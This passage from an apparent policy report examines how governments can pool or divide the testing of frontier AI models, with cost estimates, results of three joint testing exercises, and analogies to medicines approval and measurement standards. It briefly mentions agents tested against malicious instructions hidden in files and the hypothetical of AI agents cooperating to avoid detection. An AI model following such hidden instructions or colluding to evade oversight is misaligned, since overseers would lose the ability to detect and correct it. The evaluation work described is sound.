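|---|---|---|
| Four separate bodies | Each tests everything | $232m |
| Joint testing | Each keeps a full body, but they split the work on each model | $172m |
| Specialisation | Each tests for one danger and employs a few people to read the others' reports | $81m |
| Reliance | One tests everything, three interpret its results | $76m |
| Shared institution | One joint body tests everything, four national teams interpret its results | $82m |
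| Private evaluators | One firm tests everything for all four, four national teams interpret its results | $82m plus the firm's profit |

Joint testing saves the least, because each country still pays the $38 million fixed cost. The other four arrangements cost about a third as much as separate bodies. Their costs differ by less than the errors in the estimates, so the choice among them depends mainly on how each one can fail.

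### Three joint exercises since 2024

The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded what each member did in them and found no later exercise.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
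| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language part | Over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, plus cyber tasks | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia |
| July 2025 | Two agents in the fraud part, two open-weight models in the cyber part | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus 119 cyber tasks | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

In the first exercise, three teams gave the same model the same school mathematics questions, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams exchanged code and logs, read transcripts together and traced the gap to how the software picked the answer out of the model's text and how many tokens the model had for reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from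 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

The reading-comprehension scores differed even more, though no team had made a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The American and British teams each stated a margin of error of less than half a point, so an official who read only one of their results would have thought it far more certain than it was.

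Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Adan and colleagues found that the US played only a minor role, commenting on the cyber analysis. An AI model scored the answers, and the people who checked its scoring disagreed with it more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate reached 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu.

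Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that human reviewers working in the same language also judged the same answers differently, even with detailed guides. The institute recommends agreeing on the grading criteria beforehand and running the tests on common infrastructure.

Nine members, not including the US, took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent could pass by refusing a harmful request, ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or completing an ordinary task without causing harm. The better agent behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, whereas the highest rates for chat models in the previous exercise were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks,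 so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe.

Automated scoring was worse for agents too. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, and a judge passed the agent because it had not finished the task. A small body therefore can't simply replace native speakers with a second AI model.

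In the cyber part, the British, Australian and EU teams started from the same settings and changed them one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Faults in the test machines appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and UK AISI's own work in 2026 showed newer models still improving at 50 million tokens. Joint advice on settings can therefore go out of date within a year.

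### What joint testing has saved

These exercises did not save any government the cost of testing a frontier model before release. They used existing models and mostly public benchmarks, because the members wanted to learn about methods. The British and American institutes have shared the more sensitive work. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access, and UK AISI lists two joint pre-release tests from that year, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

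Smaller groups can also follow up on a question from a larger exercise. After the third exercise, the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested how agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and reported the results in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Each institute could learn from the other's methods, and two teams have far less to coordinate than ten.

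Joint testing may not teach every member to test alone. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The published reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and Canada may have preferred its role. But if Singapore had withdrawn, Kenya would have had tasks and trained reviewers but, as far as the records show, no way to run the tests. Only Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises, so the programme depends heavily on them.

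Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make the exercises slower and more expensive at first, because inexperienced teams make mistakes that others have to find. But more bodies could continue the exercises if a leading member dropped out.

### What the Network agrees on and what is still open

In February 2026 the Network's members published eight points of agreement, including the reporting principles described earlier. They also agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, match their elicitation effort to the purpose of the test, check the quality of their results, show that the results are valid, report each evaluation separately, and consider different languages and cultures.

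These points are broad enough that a government could sign up to them without changing much. The five open questions were harder:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm
- what to prioritise when money, people and time are short
- which information to share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, instead of the model alone

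By July, three institutes had each written about one of them, according to AISI. Singapore discussed testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold dangerous datasets and methods for getting around safeguards. France advised evaluators with little money to first identify whose decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then run a cheap test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. This is good advice for a small body, which could otherwise spend its year on results nobody needs.

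The Network's July 2026 guidance is more detailed than these principles, but it mainly covers automated tests that already exist. It leaves out how to build new tests, interpret results, attack safeguards, evaluate agents or run studies with people. Members therefore share instructions for the cheapest tests, but each must still work out most of the expensive ones itself. AISI says members will next try to agree on best practice, with a focus on agents.

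### Dividing the dangers and the languages

If small bodies divide the subjects between them, with one testing only cyber-attacks and another only biology, they pay each subject's fixed cost only once. Specialising could also help them bargain with AI companies, as METR's narrow expertise helped it with OpenAI.

If each body specialises in one risk, a single failure can leave that risk with no tester. Suppose each of four bodies has a 20% chance of failing in a given year, as in the earlier example, and that they fail independently. All four would work in only 41% of years (0.8⁴), so at least one risk would have no tester in the other 59%. Having two bodies for each risk would raise the chance of full coverage to 85%, but eight single-risk bodies would cost about $136 million.

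A cheaper solution is to name a deputy body for each subject. The $81 million estimate already includes two specialists at each body in each of the other three subjects, to read reports. A pair that also held a copy of the closed body's tasks could take over its work. A cyber evaluation takes 16 person-weeks, so two people would need at least eight weeks and the results would come late, but the knowledge would be kept. Governments would have to arrange this before the specialist body closed, because its staff might leave within weeks and its tasks could end up in an archive that nobody else may open.

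Members already specialise by language to some extent. In the third exercise, Kenya covered Kiswahili, Canada covered Farsi, and Japan and South Korea covered their own languages. Kenya is the Network's only African member, so if its institute closed, no other member would have an equally good reason to keep testing in Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member to specialise in Hindi or Telugu, which were two of the three languages in which automated scoring was least reliable.

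Universities and volunteer communities could cover part of such a gap. Masakhane, an African research community, built AfroBench, a collection of tests in 64 African languages. But Masakhane relied on temporary computing credits from Google and OpenAI, so it could not count on being able to test the next generation of models. A government that wanted Masakhane to test models on its behalf would have to provide ongoing funding as well as pay for individual projects.

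A division of subjects also covers only the dangers that governments thought of when they drew it up. Two specialist bodies may each assume that a new danger, such as AI agents that cooperate to avoid detection, belongs to the other. Someone has to keep a small budget for subjects that no body has been assigned.

### Relying on another country's results

Secrecy is the main obstacle to relying on another country's results. Testers keep their best tasks private because a test loses its value once companies have trained on it. A reader abroad therefore can't check whether the tasks measure what the report claims.

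Even published results can mislead a reader who has only the summary. The third exercise tested the effect of raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random. According to UK AISI's summary, higher temperatures reduced Model F's accuracy and left Model E's largely unaffected, but the full report by Seah and colleagues says the reverse. The models were anonymous, so the mistake did no harm. A government deciding about a particular model would want the full report and preferably the data behind it.

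Companies also limit what a tester can pass on, because they share unreleased models and technical details in confidence. Thurnherr warned in a 2025 proposal that a company may share less if an institute spreads this information too widely.

Thurnherr suggests that before sharing something useful, the British and American institutes ask whether it includes sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. They should share it with the whole Network if both answers are no, and hold it back for now if either is yes. Unclear cases require judgement.

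| Decision | Information | Who would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | The whole Network |
| Judge each case | Early research, forecasts of future abilities, detailed test methods, results after a model's release | Depends on the institute's domestic priorities |
| Hold back | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and trade secrets, reports of cyber-attacks on AI companies | Perhaps a few trusted allies, bilaterally |

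This is a sensible way to protect access, and relying governments would get software and standards early. But they might get the results they need most, those on dangerous models, only after release, when they could still warn hospitals or banks but could no longer affect the company's decision. Thurnherr also warns that sharing too much could spread the same mistakes to every institute.

She expected the proposal to need frequent changes, and events in 2026 showed why. She had assumed that the British institute would have information others lacked, but in September it had no access to Anthropic's newest model and so had no results on it to share. A government that relies on another country's institute should plan for times when that institute has nothing to report.

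A body that relies on another's test results can check them without the secret tasks leaving the testing body's offices. It could send two specialists there to read a random sample of transcripts. If they found no errors in 59 transcripts, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all transcripts contained one (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The visit would take a few weeks of staff time, and the company's terms would have to allow it. The specialists could still miss a fault in the design of the tasks, so they would also have to read some of the code.

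### One institution for many countries

The EU AI Office tests and regulates for 27 countries. If it cost as much as the $58 million body in the illustrative budget, each country's equal share would be about $2.1 million a year, less than half the cost of a team that only interprets results. The EU also needs only one secure facility, can bargain on behalf of a very large market, and has the legal powers described earlier.

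But if the shared body fails, all its members lose their testing at once. At the earlier 20% failure rate, four countries sharing one body would have no tests in one year out of five. Four specialists would leave gaps more often, but usually in only one subject. Both arrangements leave 20% of the work undone on average, so the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose every test in the same year.

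Members also have to agree on where the body sits, whom it hires and what it tests first. The AI Office is under pressure to balance nationalities, which slows its recruitment. Germany is creating its own institute even though the AI Office exists. If several large members did the same, the EU would pay for a shared body and for most of the duplication that body was meant to prevent.

A broader proposal from 2023 was for an international AI Safety Project, a large research collaboration modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European countries fund together. The project would give safety researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models. The proposal identified two main difficulties. Companies might not want to give an international institution access to their models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work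 has the most direct effect.

Both difficulties look at least as serious for a testing body. The June 2026 export-control order covered all foreign nationals, so an American company would have needed an exemption to give an international team access to the restricted models. CERN's members build their own accelerator and can all use it, whereas a pooled AI institution would depend on models owned by a few companies in one country, unless its members also paid to train their own.

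Governments have found it easier to pool research money than to share tests, because researchers can usually publish what they learn. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, has over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries. Its backers include Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also back the project, but their support would be harder to accept if it funded people to evaluate their models.

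### Buying tests from private evaluators

A private firm can pay market salaries, start quickly and spread its fixed costs over many customers. If four governments each paid a quarter of a firm's $58 million in costs and each kept its own $6 million team to interpret the results, each would spend about $20 million plus its share of the firm's profit. A government that was the firm's only customer would cover the whole $58 million, so it would gain speed and flexibility but wouldn't save money.

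The cheapest way for a testing firm to spread its costs is to sell to AI companies as well as governments, but this weakens its independence. A firm that earns most of its income from an AI company has a reason not to embarrass that company, and its contract may forbid it to tell a government what it has found. The firm also knows more about its own work than the government does, so the government's interpreting team would have to be good enough to notice a weak test. The government would also have to answer to the public for an accident such as Irregular's configuration error.

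Official quality checks could help a small country choose a firm. Singapore plans to certify private testing firms, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The EU AI Office's proposed scores for evaluators could also help. In an October 2026 workshop report, the European Commission notes that outside experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence, so these criteria may be hard to define. For example, a rule could limit the share of a firm's income that comes from any one AI company, but if the limit were too strict, few experienced firms would qualify.

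A private supplier may also close, raise its prices or sell itself to an AI company. A government could protect itself by owning the tasks it pays for and requiring the firm to hand over its code and logs, so that another firm could continue the work. This costs more at the start, because the firm would need permission to reuse those private tasks for other customers.

### How Europe approves medicines

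European medicines regulators combine reliance, specialisation and a shared institution. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU can apply to the European Medicines Agency. A committee of national experts chooses two of its members to lead the assessment, and their national agencies do most of the scientific work. The other countries can comment and object. The committee normally gives an opinion within 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then makes a decision that applies in every member state.

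A second route relies even more on a single country. One national agency assesses the medicine, and the others accept its decision unless they see a potential serious risk to public health. Fees from companies pay for much of the work, so a small agency can earn money by assessing a medicine in a field it knows well.

This comparison holds best for what happens when a specialist leaves. When Britain left the EU, the agency transferred responsibility for more than 370 medicines to regulators in other countries. It could do so because they all worked under the same law, used the same kind of files and already took part in the committee. Evaluation bodies could prepare for such a departure by using common report formats and naming a second body for each subject in advance.

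The comparison is weaker on time and legal force. A medicine can't go on sale without approval, so the company has to hand over its evidence and wait. AI companies can release a general-purpose model without permission, and an evaluation body may have two weeks to assess it, where medicines regulators have months. Medicines regulators also mostly check trials that the company has run, while evaluation bodies run many of their own tests. The EU's members can rely on one another's agencies because the same courts and confidentiality rules bind them all, but the Network's ten members don't all share courts or confidentiality rules.

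The medicines system would be easiest to copy inside the EU. The AI Office could ask the German and French institutes to lead the assessment of a model, let other countries' experts question the results and keep the legal decision in Brussels. This would give national institutes a clear job, though the office would need to make sure that the two small teams did not compete with its own for specialists.

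### How measurement institutes accept one another's results

National measurement institutes maintain a country's standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage. In 1999 the directors of institutes in 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise one another's calibrations, so that manufacturers would not have to recalibrate an instrument for every country where they sold their products.

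Each institute first has to show what it can do. In a comparison test, several institutes measure the same object, or closely matched ones, and a coordinator compares their results with a reference value. Experts from other institutes also review each laboratory's quality controls. An institute then lists the measurements it can make and their uncertainty in a public database, and the others accept its certificates within those limits. The basic test of agreement is

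|x − x_ref| ≤ U

Here x is the institute's result, x_ref is the reference value and U is the uncertainty of the difference between them, usually at 95% confidence.

The Network's first exercise was close to such a test, with Llama 3.1 as the travelling object. It had no reference value, but the American and British results can be compared. If their stated margins are standard errors, U is about 1.5 points for the school mathematics questions and the scores differ by 1.6, so they are at the edge of agreement. For reading comprehension, U is about 1 point and the scores differ by 9.4, so they disagree. The two teams would have to agree on how to prompt the model before either could accept the other's score.

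This approach would suit a small body because it could ask others to recognise its competence in one narrow area. Kenya's institute, for example, could show that its reviewers score Kiswahili answers reliably and leave cyber-attack testing to others. It would still need enough staff and computing power to take part in the comparison. The arrangement therefore makes it safer to rely on a small body that is already competent, but it can't make up for a lack of competence.

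The analogy with measurement laboratories is limited in two ways. A standard for mass can stay useful for decades, while an AI test may be too easy after a year, so institutes would have to repeat their comparisons much more often. The right reference value is also less clear. A result far above the others is probably wrong when laboratories weigh the same object, but when institutes look for the most a model can do, it may come from the team that worked hardest. Averaging the scores would hide that team's finding. Institutes would have to check transcripts for cheating, exclude any scores that relied on it, and use the highest remaining score as the reference.

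Open-weight models would be the natural choice for a comparison, because every institute can run exactly the same version without a company's permission. If ten bodies each ran one cyber evaluation a year, at the earlier estimate of $100,000 to $380,000 per evaluation, the total would be $1 million to $3.8 million, less than a tenth of the annual cost of one full body.
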